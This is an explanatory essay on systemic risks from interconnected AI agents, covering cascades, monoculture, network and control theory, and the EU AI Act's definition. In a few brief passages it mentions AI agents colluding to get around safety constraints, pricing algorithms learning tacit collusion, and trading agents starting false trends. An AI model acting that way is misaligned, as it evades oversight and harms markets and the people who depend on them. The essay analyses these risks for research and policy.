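# AI, interconnection and systemic risks that no single actor can control or forecast

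## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through the links between the parts of a system and impairs the whole. Economists developed the idea to explain how the collapse of one bank can bring down others. Some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Firms, markets, infrastructure and public services increasingly depend on the same AI models and on AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. These researchers argue that nobody can steer or predict the resulting system, even when every part works as designed.

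An invented case illustrates this kind of failure. Four wholesalers of infant formula each use an AI purchasing agent instructed to keep ten days of stock. A storm closes a port for a day, and each agent orders a little extra. The manufacturer's pricing system raises the price when orders rise, as its owner intended. The four agents treat the rising price as a sign that a shortage is coming, so they order more. Within an hour they have bought a month of output, and pharmacies that buy from other suppliers can't get any, although the factory is producing as much as ever. An engineer who inspected any one of the five systems would find it working properly.

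The general claim has four parts:

1. **Linkage.** AI connects organisations and systems that used to be separate.
2. **Joint failure.** Connected systems can fail as a whole although each part works.
3. **No control.** No single actor can steer the whole or stop such a failure.
4. **No forecast.** No single actor can tell in advance when or how such a failure will come.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. The wholesalers' story illustrates only joint failure, because the manufacturer could have ended the run by capping orders per customer, and anyone who knew all five sets of instructions could have predicted it.

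The literature often fails to separate the parts of the claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) locates systemic risk in the interaction of AI systems that each work as designed, and concludes that such risks are particularly hard to predict and control because of emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interaction and that nobody designed any member to produce. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 experts, suspects that "we're just going to lose track/control of the complex system" that millions of agents will form. This comment combines losing track and losing control, which can happen separately. Another comment in the same study accepts that the systems are linked but disputes the lack of control. It treats multi-agent systems more as a catalyst of other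 risks than as a risk of their own, and holds that proper controls on deployed systems can mitigate, for instance, cyberattacks that several agents coordinate.

### How AI links organisations

AI-mediated interconnection is dependence between organisations or systems that operates through AI. It can arise in three ways, and the wholesalers can serve as an example of each.

They might share a model or a provider. Suppose that all four license the same forecasting model, and that it misreads the port's notice as a month-long closure. All four over-order at the same moment, though none is reacting to another. This uniformity is usually called monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers use the same model or closely similar ones. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of a systematic bias in a leading language model, which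 would distort hiring, lending and content moderation together because applications in all those sectors run on that model.

Automated systems can also react to each other's decisions without sharing a component or exchanging messages, as in the price spiral of the original story. Something similar already happens in financial markets, where trading algorithms adapt their strategies to one another's behaviour.

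If the agents can communicate, one purchasing agent can set off the same run without any change in price by sending the others a false report of a shortage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, lists several hazards of this sort: one agent's error can grow as it passes through a chain of others, information can leak into contexts where it does not belong, and agents can work together to get around safety constraints that bind each individually.

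The price spiral is a cascade, a sequence in which each failure raises the chance of further failures. The misread port notice produces a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail at once because they share a component or a flaw, without trouble passing from one to another. Slowing or cutting the link between orders and prices would halt the cascade but would not prevent the common-mode failure. To prevent that, some of the wholesalers would have to use a different forecasting model from the rest. Speed matters mostly for cascades. Engineers call a link tightly coupled when it is so direct and fast that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. An hour of automatic ordering is tight coupling if the human buyers look at their purchases once a day.

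A real failure can be both common-mode and cascading. Helbing (2011), in *FuturICT*, recounts how Skype, the internet telephone service, sent out a faulty automatic update on 22 December 2010. The update crashed most of the "super-nodes" on which the network relied, which was a common-mode failure. The super-nodes then restarted and overwhelmed Skype's central servers, taking the service down worldwide, which was a cascade. Helbing classifies the whole episode as a cascading effect. He also classifies a hypothetical solar storm that disables unshielded electronics everywhere at once as a cascading effect, although it need not involve a cascade.

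### From FuturICT to the Cooperative AI Foundation

Helbing, who works on complex systems at ETH Zurich, wrote the manifesto for FuturICT, a proposed European research programme. He argued that the world had changed from one of weakly connected parts to one of strongly connected parts, but that people still managed it as though the parts were what mattered. He wrote that in strongly connected systems, events move faster, extreme events are more frequent and can reach the whole system, behaviour is hard to predict, and "opportunities for external control are very limited". He hardly discussed AI in the present sense, but he counted software agents among the billions of interacting elements, noted that automated strategies already made most transactions in the financial system, and complained that engineers usually did not test how the components of information systems interact.

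Helbing's position was milder than the claim now derived from it. He expected probabilistic short-term forecasts to become possible, much as they are for the weather. Individuals are complicated, he reasoned, but herding, norms and laws make collective behaviour simpler, so that it depends mostly on a small fraction of the variables. He also expected a kind of control. Conventional traffic control computes a plan for, say, a typical Monday morning, but no actual Monday morning matches it exactly. Traffic lights that measure the flow in and out of their own road sections, and coordinate with their neighbours, reduce average delays for every kind of road user. Helbing thought it hopeless to steer such a system from the top, element by element. He was writing a bid for research money, which gave him reason to present the problem as both urgent and soluble. He returned to the argument in a 2013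 paper on globally networked risks.

By February 2025, the interacting elements had become AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report with more than forty authors, sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on opposite driving conventions. One copy learned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) without fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) with it. Because the experimenters built in the incompatibility, the figure doesn't measure how often such clashes happen on their own.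 The experiment does show that two models can fail together when neither is defective. It only weakly supports the idea that nobody could forecast such a failure, because someone who knew both conventions would have foreseen the clash, though a developer who tested only one of the models would have missed it.

The report uses *conflict* broadly, for any case in which agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Its most everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which would leave nobody able to book a table if everyone had such an assistant.

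*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins 28% higher after adoption in markets with two competitors. An algorithm can learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable, even if its developer did not intend it to.

The report then adds seven risk factors, which can produce any of these failures. The two most relevant to the claim are "network effects", in which small changes in the agents or how they are connected lead to large changes in group behaviour, and "destabilising dynamics", the feedback loops that arise when systems keep adapting to one another. The other five are information asymmetries, selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (new goals or capabilities of the group) and security weaknesses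 specific to groups of agents.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in their report that "the majority of these risks have not yet emerged" and that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's short announcement, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, includes the same caveat. The report's taxonomy is therefore mostly a list of possible risks, with some early cases. The report also left out nearly all the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness, which a full estimate of systemic risk would have to count. Ten months after the report, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) still described the study of such risks as being at its beginning.

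### Three strengths of "cannot"

The parts of the claim about control and forecasting both turn on the word "cannot", and people use it in at least three senses.

The claim may mean that control or forecasting is *impossible in principle*, that is, no amount of information, computing power or authority would be enough. Helbing comes close to this when he writes that even the most powerful computers cannot optimise the behaviour of a strongly connected system in real time, because too many elements interact. But his point is about computing power and about finding the best course, and keeping a system away from collapse may take much less.

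It may mean *impossible for any one actor, given the information and powers that actor has*. Each wholesaler knows its own stock and the current price, but it doesn't know the other three agents' instructions and can't switch those agents off. A regulator with access to all five systems would know the instructions and could switch the agents off. Hammond and colleagues describe a real obstacle of this type. Developers may need to test their agents together because the agents will interact once deployed, but commercial secrecy can prevent such tests. The words "no single actor" fit this sense best.

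The claim that no single actor can forecast these risks may also mean only that nobody has done so yet. On 4 November 2006 a power line at Ems in Germany went out of service so that a ship could pass, and a chain reaction left large parts of Europe without electricity. According to Helbing, the analysis beforehand had not checked what would happen if another line failed at the same time. Nobody foresaw the blackout, but someone could have run that check. Much of the writing on AI agents supports the claim only in this sense. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes group hazards as unpredictable from tests of single agents. That leaves open whether tests of groups would predict them, and Hammond and colleagues call for such tests.

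The claim that no single actor can forecast or control a risk has three senses, and each needs different proof. A failure that surprised everyone shows only that nobody had forecast it. To show that one actor could not have forecast or controlled it, an investigator has to identify the information or authority that the actor lacked. Showing that forecasting or control is impossible in principle requires a theorem, and no list of accidents can substitute for one. The remedies also differ. More testing helps when nobody has yet tried to forecast or control the risk, and pooled information or a common authority helps when one actor has too little of either. If forecasting or control is impossible in principle, people can only limit the damage.

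The claim may also be true of control but not of forecasting, or the reverse. Meteorologists can forecast storms that they cannot stop, and a rule that halts trading after prices fall by a set amount can work even if nobody predicted the fall.

### Systemic risk in finance and in the EU AI Act

In finance, "systemic risk" means risk to the system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues trace the term through several definitions. One of the most cited, by Kaufman and Scott, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". A later one, by Schwarcz, adds the mechanism, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Under either definition, the first institution to fail can be of any kind, including a small bank.

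The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The recitals, which explain the law's purposes, state the link to capability more directly. In the European Commission's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The test for high-impact capabilities appears in *Article 51* of an annotated edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a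 non-profit organisation. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps), and the Commission can also designate a model by decision. Designation brings duties to assess and reduce the risk and to report serious incidents.

Hacker and colleagues call the link to advanced capabilities a conceptual error. They argue that research on systemic risk in finance focuses on interactions, while the Act focuses on the properties of one component. They examine what "specific" could mean and reluctantly conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A risk that is equally high in old and new models therefore falls outside the definition. A model can even lose its status because competitors have overtaken it, although its uses and dangers haven't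 changed.

In the infant-formula case, if the purchasing agents use cheap, older models, the run on stock is a systemic failure in the financial sense but not a systemic risk under Article 3(65). The word "foreseeable" raises another difficulty, which bears on the claim about forecasting. On a plain reading, harm that nobody could reasonably foresee counts only once it has occurred, or if the models' reach is enough to bring the risk within the definition.

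The Act's definition covers risks that spread along the value chain, from a model into the products that other firms build on it. It therefore captures the shared-model route, at least for the most advanced models, but not risks that arise when systems react to one another or exchange messages. Hacker and colleagues also accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to place duties only on some providers, such as a clear threshold or relief for small firms. They propose stating such limits openly as limits on who must comply, and using "systemic risk" for the wider danger. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises concern other matters, including later dates for the duties on high-risk systems and a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material.

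## Network theory: how a small failure becomes a general one

Long before AI agents existed, researchers had explained how a connected system can fail even when each part works. Sociologists based one explanation on industrial accidents, and physicists and economists based others on the mathematics of networks. These researchers disagree about how far people can prevent such failures and whether more links make a system weaker or stronger.

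### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. They feared the cooling system was overfull and cut back the emergency water, which left the reactor core uncovered. The stuck valve and the misleading light were ordinary faults. Perrow blamed their combination, which nobody had foreseen and which the operators couldn't understand while it was happening.

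Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, also means that steps must follow a fixed order and that there is little slack. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of small faults, and tight coupling leaves no time to understand them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know most of the ways it can fail.

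Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system even more complex. Staff may also take less care when they know a backup exists, and managers may use the added margin to run the plant faster. Perrow concluded that society should radically redesign such technologies or, if it can't, give them up.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. They looked at American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They accepted that complexity and tight coupling can cause accidents but denied that the accidents are inevitable. Roberts proposed calling an organisation "high-reliability" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.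 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later attributed such records to habits of attention. Staff treat a small error as a symptom of something wrong in the system, and in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

Perrow can explain why investigators of a disaster may find only minor faults and no culprit. He is much weaker on how often disasters should occur, which makes his theory hard to refute. A plant with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 74% chance of running for thirty years without a catastrophe. The Berkeley group can explain how organisations keep dangerous technology safe from day to day, but it chose successful organisations to study, so some of what it saw may have been luck.

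Their reply applies only partly to AI-mediated interconnection. The organisations they studied had a clear hierarchy, highly trained staff and immediate feedback on decisions. Air traffic control is the closest to the AI case because it handles aircraft from many competing airlines, but one controller can order any of those aircraft to wait. The four wholesalers of infant formula have no shared controller, and their agents complete the run on stock within an hour.

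### A cascade by hand

Perrow gave reasons why small faults combine but no way of calculating how far the trouble spreads. The simplest calculation supposes that every unit in a network has eight others that depend on it. When a unit fails, each of its dependents fails with probability *p*. The first failure then causes 8*p* further failures on average, those cause (8*p*)², and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

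1 + 8*p* + (8*p*)² + (8*p*)³ + … = 1 / (1 − 8*p*), as long as 8*p* is below 1.

| Chance that a dependent fails (*p*) | Further failures caused directly (8*p*) | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure spreads no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 5 | 43% |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 25 | 36% |
| 0.125 | 1 | no finite limit | 34% |

Raising *p* by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.12, makes the expected damage five times as large. At 0.125, each failure causes one more on average, and the expected damage is no longer finite.

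The last column changes far less than the one before it. Even at *p* = 0.12, more than a third of first failures cause no others, so a minority of long cascades accounts for most of the average of 25. At *p* = 0.15, which is above the threshold, about 65% of cascades still die out, and the other 35% keep growing until the network runs short of working units. An operator who has seen several failures die out therefore can't conclude that the next one will.

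The formula assumes a network so large and sparse that a cascade rarely reaches a unit that has already failed or that depends on two failed units. Real networks are finite, so "no finite limit" means that a cascade can reach a large share of the network. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, so each dependent's chance of failing stays at *p* whatever has happened elsewhere. If a unit weakens with every supplier it loses, *p* rises as the cascade grows and the formula underestimates the total.

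Shared AI models would break the assumption of independence in another way. If all eight dependents of a unit run the same model, they may fail together or survive together. With *p* at 0.10, the expected total is still 5, but nine in ten first failures now do no further harm, while the tenth takes down eight more units at once. An observer could learn very little from a long run of harmless failures about what the harmful one will do.

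Near the threshold, cascades are easier to control than to forecast. To distinguish a *p* of 0.12 from one of 0.125 with a margin of two standard errors, an analyst would have to observe about 17,000 dependents of failed units, and few real systems fail often enough for that. But if *p* is 0.12, cutting each unit's dependents from eight to six reduces the expected total number of failures from 25 to less than 4, and doing so doesn't require knowing where the first failure will occur.

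Researchers can roughly estimate from real events how failures spread. In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) studied 50 global risks from a World Economic Forum report, including water shortages, cyber attacks and financial collapse. They linked two risks if experts consulted by the Forum had said they influenced each other. They then used news and other sources to determine which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. A model in which active risks can trigger the risks linked to them matched this record significantly better than a model without links.

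Szymanski and colleagues also calculated each risk's "contagion potential", the average number of further risks it sets off when it alone is active, which corresponds to 8*p* in the calculation above. Severe income disparity scored highest. Cyber attacks occurred often but set off few other risks. These results depend on expert opinion about which risks influence which. The simple formula does not apply to this network because it is far from sparse, with about 21 links per risk among only 50 risks.

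### Helbing's two simulations

Helbing's 2013 paper *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, which returns to the argument of FuturICT, defines systemic risk as the risk that a local failure will cascade through a network of connected components, with possible damage that grows without bound as the network grows. This definition excludes pure common-mode failures, in which components fail from a shared cause without affecting one another. Helbing restates the threshold for a runaway cascade in terms of speed, with damage growing when damaged parts harm others faster than they themselves recover.

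Helbing's clearest example is a dense crowd, which involves no technology. When people are packed closely enough, they can't help passing on the pushes they receive. The forces add up from body to body and throw people about in waves, until some stumble and others fall over them. Small movements that would die away in a looser crowd grow once the density passes a critical point. Nobody needs to behave badly for this to happen, so he argues that policing aimed at better behaviour can't prevent such disasters. He believes that modern societies are moving towards this kind of instability as systems grow, networks become denser, innovation speeds up and managers cut reserves to save money.

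He supports the argument with two computer simulations, the first of which concerns cooperation. He placed 50 agents on a ring of 100 sites, joined each site to its four nearest neighbours, and then added links at random. Neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 6 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 while the cooperator earns 1. After playing, an agent moves with probability 0.5 to the best empty site within four steps. It then copies its most successful neighbour, if that neighbour earned more than it did, and with probability 0.1 it changes its behaviour at random. All the agents start as defectors.

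As Helbing added links, the average share of cooperators over 100 runs rose, then collapsed once the links passed a certain density. A plausible reason is that a few extra links help cooperators find one another, while many links expose every group of cooperators to defectors. The agents' rules stayed the same, so someone who had tested only the sparse network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the dense one. The simulation doesn't show where the turning point would be for any real group of people or AI agents.

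The second simulation adds the cost of repair. Its 2,500 nodes form a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite sides are joined, so each node has four neighbours. A few nodes also have a one-way link to a distant node. At every step, a healthy node becomes infected spontaneously with probability 0.001, and each infected neighbour infects it with probability 0.08. An infected node recovers with probability 0.4 per step, but only if a common fund can pay the cost of 80. Every healthy node pays 1 into the fund at each step.

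These settings put the system close to the threshold from the start. While the fund has money, an infected node stays infected for 2.5 steps on average and infects at most 0.8 others in that time (4 × 0.08 × 2.5). Each spontaneous infection leads to at most five in all, as in the second row of the table. About 2.5 spontaneous infections occur per step, so the fund pays out at most about 1,000 and takes in nearly 2,500. But a node with a fifth outgoing link infects up to one other, which is the threshold, and as shortcuts are added, payments can exceed income. When the fund is empty, no node recovers and the infection spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that people should try hard to stop cascades early, when the damage is small and may not look threatening.

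Helbing chose the simulation's numbers rather than measuring them. The simulation shows that a system can run at a surplus until shortly before it collapses. It doesn't show whether any actual economy depends on a repair fund in this way, and the little evidence there is doesn't favour the idea. Szymanski and colleagues tried a version of their model in which inactive risks help connected active ones to subside, much as healthy nodes finance recovery in Helbing's grid. The best fit to the record gave that help a strength of zero. But the record covers thirteen years without a general collapse, so it can't show what happens once the means of repair are gone.

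Although Helbing uses the phrase "global time bomb", he still expects some probabilistic forecasting to be possible. When a cascade will start is often unpredictable, but its later course may be less so. Cascades are also more likely to start at weak points, just as most traffic jams start at known bottlenecks. He says some outcomes are impossible to predict even with all the data in the world, but he limits this claim to systems whose event sizes follow certain heavy-tailed distributions.

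### Two networks that need each other

Power stations rely on communication networks for control, and communication networks need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues analysed such pairs of networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). When a power station fails, the communication node it supplies stops working. That may cut other communication nodes off from their network, so the power stations that depend on those nodes fail as well. Failures can pass back and forth between the two networks many times.

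The effect is large even in a simple case. Take two very large networks with random links, four per unit on average, and let each unit depend on one partner in the other network. A unit works only while its partner works and while it is connected to the main body of its own network. In a single network, random failures would shrink the main body gradually, and three-quarters of the units would have to fail before it disappeared. In the linked pair, the failure of about 39% of the units in one network destroys both. As failures pass that point, the share of units still working in each network drops from about 31% to practically zero. Helbing's list of surprises in connected systems includes this possibility of sudden failure where people expect gradual decline.

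AI could create more such pairs. A grid operator might come to depend on forecasts from an AI service whose data centre depends on the same grid. The calculation assumes, however, that each unit fails as soon as its partner does. Data centres can have backup generators, and engineers can run a grid on yesterday's forecast for a while. If enough units can keep working without their partners, the decline becomes gradual again.

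### When links protect

Links can spread harm, but they can also limit it by sharing out a loss. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that dense links between banks absorb small shocks and transmit large ones.

In a hypothetical network of ten banks, each can absorb a loss of 10. One bank fails and leaves its creditors 45 short. If it owes money equally to the other nine, each loses 5 and survives. If instead the banks form a chain in which each owes money only to the next, the first creditor loses 45, absorbs 10 and passes on 35. The first four creditors fail, and the fifth absorbs the remaining 5. With a shortfall of 180, spreading the loss across all nine creditors no longer helps, because each loses 20 and fails. Two unconnected groups of five banks would then do better, since one group would collapse but the other would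 lose nothing.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, apply the same reasoning to the world economy. Trade lets other regions make up for a local shortage, but it also lets a large disruption spread. They borrow an image from earlier work, in which 100 ladders leaning against a wall are tied together. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once.

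This seems to contradict the cascade formula, in which more dependents always meant more failures. But the formula held *p* constant as the number of dependents grew. When a bank has more creditors, each bears a smaller share of the loss, so *p*, each creditor's chance of failing, drops. Whether extra links help therefore depends partly on whether what travels along them is divided, as a loss is, or copied.

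Dense links protect banks against small shocks because financial losses are divided among many of them. Most of the links that AI creates carry information, which is copied in full. A false report of a shortage reaches the tenth purchasing agent as complete as it reached the first, and a flaw in a shared model is present in every firm that uses the model. Much AI-mediated interconnection may therefore lack the protection that banks get from dense links. Additional links can still help in some cases. An agent with several independent sources can compare them and discard the one that disagrees, and a wholesaler who can buy from five manufacturers is safer than one who can buy from only one. But sources that all run on the same model are not independent, so comparing them is of little use.

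### Scenarios for AI agents

In December 2025, three researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin applied this kind of thinking to AI agents. Their study, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, sorts group behaviour by its feedback loops, following an older classification by Jochen Fromm. A system with only reinforcing loops tends to escalate, while one that also has damping loops can settle. The researchers surveyed published experiments and then built two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare benefits.

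In the first scenario, households, power traders and grid operators all use AI agents. An optimistic forecast for renewable energy prompts some trading agents to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other agents buy because the price is rising. The trade press reports the rise, which attracts more buyers, and the price stops reflecting the cost of producing electricity until some shock brings it down. (The forecast is an odd trigger, since plentiful wind and sun would normally make electricity cheaper.) The researchers argue that a temporary bout of imitation among some trading agents could be enough to cause this. They don't claim that mature agents would follow a trend blindly and indefinitely.

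They then add agents that trade against the trend and agents that start false trends to profit from them. They argue, without running a simulation, that this mixture could drive the market into chaotic cycles of bubbles and crashes. By the logic of the cascade calculation, the outcome would depend on two things the study does not estimate: how much further buying each purchase sets off, and whether the agents that trade against the trend have enough money to stop it.

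The welfare scenario is a cascade without tight coupling. An agent in one government office flags an applicant as high-risk, perhaps wrongly. The flag passes to other offices, whose agents treat their agreement as confirmation. Flagged applicants face more checks and delays, so some stop applying. The system counts the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the authorities cut the budget. Months or years may pass between steps, and officials could intervene at any of them if they notice what is happening. The researchers extrapolated this sequence from real cases of simpler automated systems, such as SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system challenged in court.

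*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* derives 17 risks in seven categories from the scenarios and the literature. The risks include herding, tacit collusion and "emergent distrust", in which some agents leave the system and so weaken it. The researchers acknowledge that the list is incomplete, that their diagrams are not formally defined and so can't be used for calculations, and that they did not examine prevention. They also measured none of the risks. The study gives reasons to think that such failures can happen, but not that they are common.

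The study includes the computer scientist John Rushby's distinction between two ways a system of safe components can become unsafe. The components may interact where nobody expected them to, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known connection. Testers can at least look for trouble along known connections, but a plan of those connections won't reveal unexpected interactions, which are the problem Perrow described in nuclear plants.

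### From a cascade to a catastrophe

Most cascades end well short of catastrophe. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the blockage to show how the world economy can magnify a small accident. They reserve the term "global catastrophe" for loss of life and well-being on a global scale, and suggest the death of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, as a rough marker.

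Their framework separates the event that starts the trouble (the hazard) from the process that enlarges it (amplification). A cascade is one kind of amplification. The harm also depends on vulnerability, which covers how easily the system leaves its normal state and how bad the alternative is. They compare the world to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a push over the rim sends it into another valley, where new forces may hold it.

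A cascade becomes a catastrophe only if it deprives people of something they can't live without, such as food, for longer than their stocks last, and if the recovery that normally follows fails. The run on infant formula falls well short of this, because a cap on orders would end it. It would come closer if it spread to staple foods in many countries at once and attempts to stop it made matters worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention a real mechanism of this kind: when world food prices jump, governments restrict trade, which usually pushes prices up further.

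They argue that the world has become more vulnerable because connections have multiplied, diversity has declined, and people depend more on technology that no individual fully understands. Their example of lost diversity is the food system, which relies increasingly on a few staple grains, companies and exporting countries. They expect AI in farming to deepen the dependence on technology. They concede that all three trends probably protect against small disruptions, but judge that the trends also make the worst outcomes more likely and more severe. They base this judgement on other people's research rather than new data, and did not quantify how the protection compares with the danger.

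They treat AI mainly as a hazard alongside nuclear weapons and pandemics. They also cite work suggesting that AI could lead to catastrophe by destabilising societies and economies, well before any system matches general human abilities. They don't trace how an ordinary failure among connected AI systems could lead to mass death, and they describe their framework as an incomplete causal model. The claim that connected AI systems could cause a global catastrophe therefore needs much more support than the claim that they could fail together.

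Their last concept, latent risk, is probably the most relevant to AI. A latent risk does no harm until the system reaches some later state. A society that adopts a complex technology often loses the simpler methods it replaced, and nobody notices the loss until the technology fails. If the wholesalers still employ buyers who can order by telephone, they can switch off all four agents and have deliveries running again the next day, but if they dismissed those buyers years ago, switching off the agents also stops deliveries.

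## What it means that no single actor can control or forecast a system

Engineers define control precisely, and statisticians can say fairly exactly when an average or a probability cannot be estimated. People usually mean something else when they say that nobody can control or forecast connected AI systems. The mathematics therefore supports less of the claim than it first seems to, and much of the claim depends on the words "no single actor".

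### When one input can steer a network

In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. The standard model is

x′ = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of the system's N units, and x′ is the rate at which they change. The matrix A records how strongly each unit affects every other unit and itself. B records which units a controller can act on directly, and u is what the controller does. In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix

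(B, AB, A²B, …, A<sup>N−1</sup>B)

has rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions. B contains the directions in which the controller pushes. AB contains the directions in which that push travels after one pass through the links, A²B those after two passes, and so on.

Suppose that unit 1 is the manufacturer's price for infant formula and unit 2 is one wholesaler's orders, both measured as deviations from normal. Each drifts back to normal if left alone, and the controller can set only the price:

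x₁′ = −x₁ + u
x₂′ = ax₁ − x₂

Then B is (1, 0) and AB is (−1, *a*). If the price affects orders, *a* is not zero, the two columns are linearly independent, and the pair is controllable. This holds whether the wholesaler buys less when the price rises or, as in the original story, more. If the wholesaler ignores the price, *a* is zero, AB is (−1, 0), the rank is 1, and the controller cannot influence the orders.

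A link can therefore extend control, but it also lets a disturbance in the price reach the orders. The link's direction matters too, because the rank would again be 1 if orders affected the price but the price didn't affect orders.

In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how many units of a large network need their own input. Researchers rarely know the strength of every link, so the paper uses a weaker test. A network passes if some choice of strengths satisfies Kalman's condition for controllability, in which case almost all other choices do too. The paper proves that a map of the links is enough to find the number of inputs. The method is to choose as many links as possible so that no two start at the same unit or end at the same unit. Every unit that no chosen link points to needs its own input. A chain needs one input, at its first unit. If one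 unit leads to three others, only one of the three links can be chosen, so three of the four units need inputs.

They applied this method to 37 real networks. Gene regulatory networks needed separate inputs at roughly 80% of their units, and the Texas power grid at about a third. A 77-member network inside a manufacturing company needed only one input. Dense networks needed fewer inputs than sparse ones. In a random network with many links, the share of units that need separate inputs is about e<sup>−k/2</sup>, where *k* is the average number of links per unit. That share is about 0.7% with ten links per unit and less than 0.005% with twenty. This result seems to contradict Helbing, who expects control to become harder as networks grow denser.

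*Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, a published reply, disputed the figure for genes, pointing out that biologists can already turn one type of mammalian cell into another efficiently. The two findings are compatible if reprogramming only has to bring the cell to one of a few states where it naturally settles, because Liu and colleagues counted the inputs needed to reach every conceivable state.

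*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) makes a more basic criticism of the model that Liu and colleagues used. In that model, a unit keeps its state forever unless another unit or an input changes it, except where the data include a link from the unit to itself. Most real things don't behave like this. Animals die, molecules break down, and neurons return to their resting level. If every unit has a self-link to represent this, all the self-links can be chosen together and no unit is left over. A single input, connected to the right units, can then control any network.

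A system with one leader and two followers shows why. If the followers add up whatever the leader sends, and it sends both the same, the difference between them never changes. If one returns to normal faster than the other, the leader can use the difference in timing to move them separately. It loses that ability if they return at exactly the same rate. Cowan and colleagues could set aside such exact matches as infinitely unlikely, but they may be common among AI agents, because firms can run copies of one model with much the same instructions. A single price can then push all four wholesalers in the same direction, which is enough for a controller who wants everyone to buy less, but it can't push them in different directions to get scarce stock to particular hospitals.

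### What Kalman's condition leaves out

Cowan and colleagues called their own result mathematically true but "neither reasonable nor practical". They did not believe one person could steer a food web, and they offered the result as a reason to ask instead whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable.

A network can be controllable in theory but require too much effort to control in practice. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) considers a row of units in which each passes half of its state to the next, and a controller acts only on the first. Whatever its length, the row satisfies Kalman's condition, the standard test of whether a system can be controlled in principle. But to move the tenth unit by 1, the controller must push the first by 512, and to move the twentieth by 1, it must push by 524,288. The energy required,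 which control theorists define as the sum of the squared inputs, quadruples with each added unit. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in a broad class of stable networks, this energy grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of controlled units stays fixed. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) likewise reports that a few well-placed inputs guarantee full control in theory, but often require too much energy to be practical.

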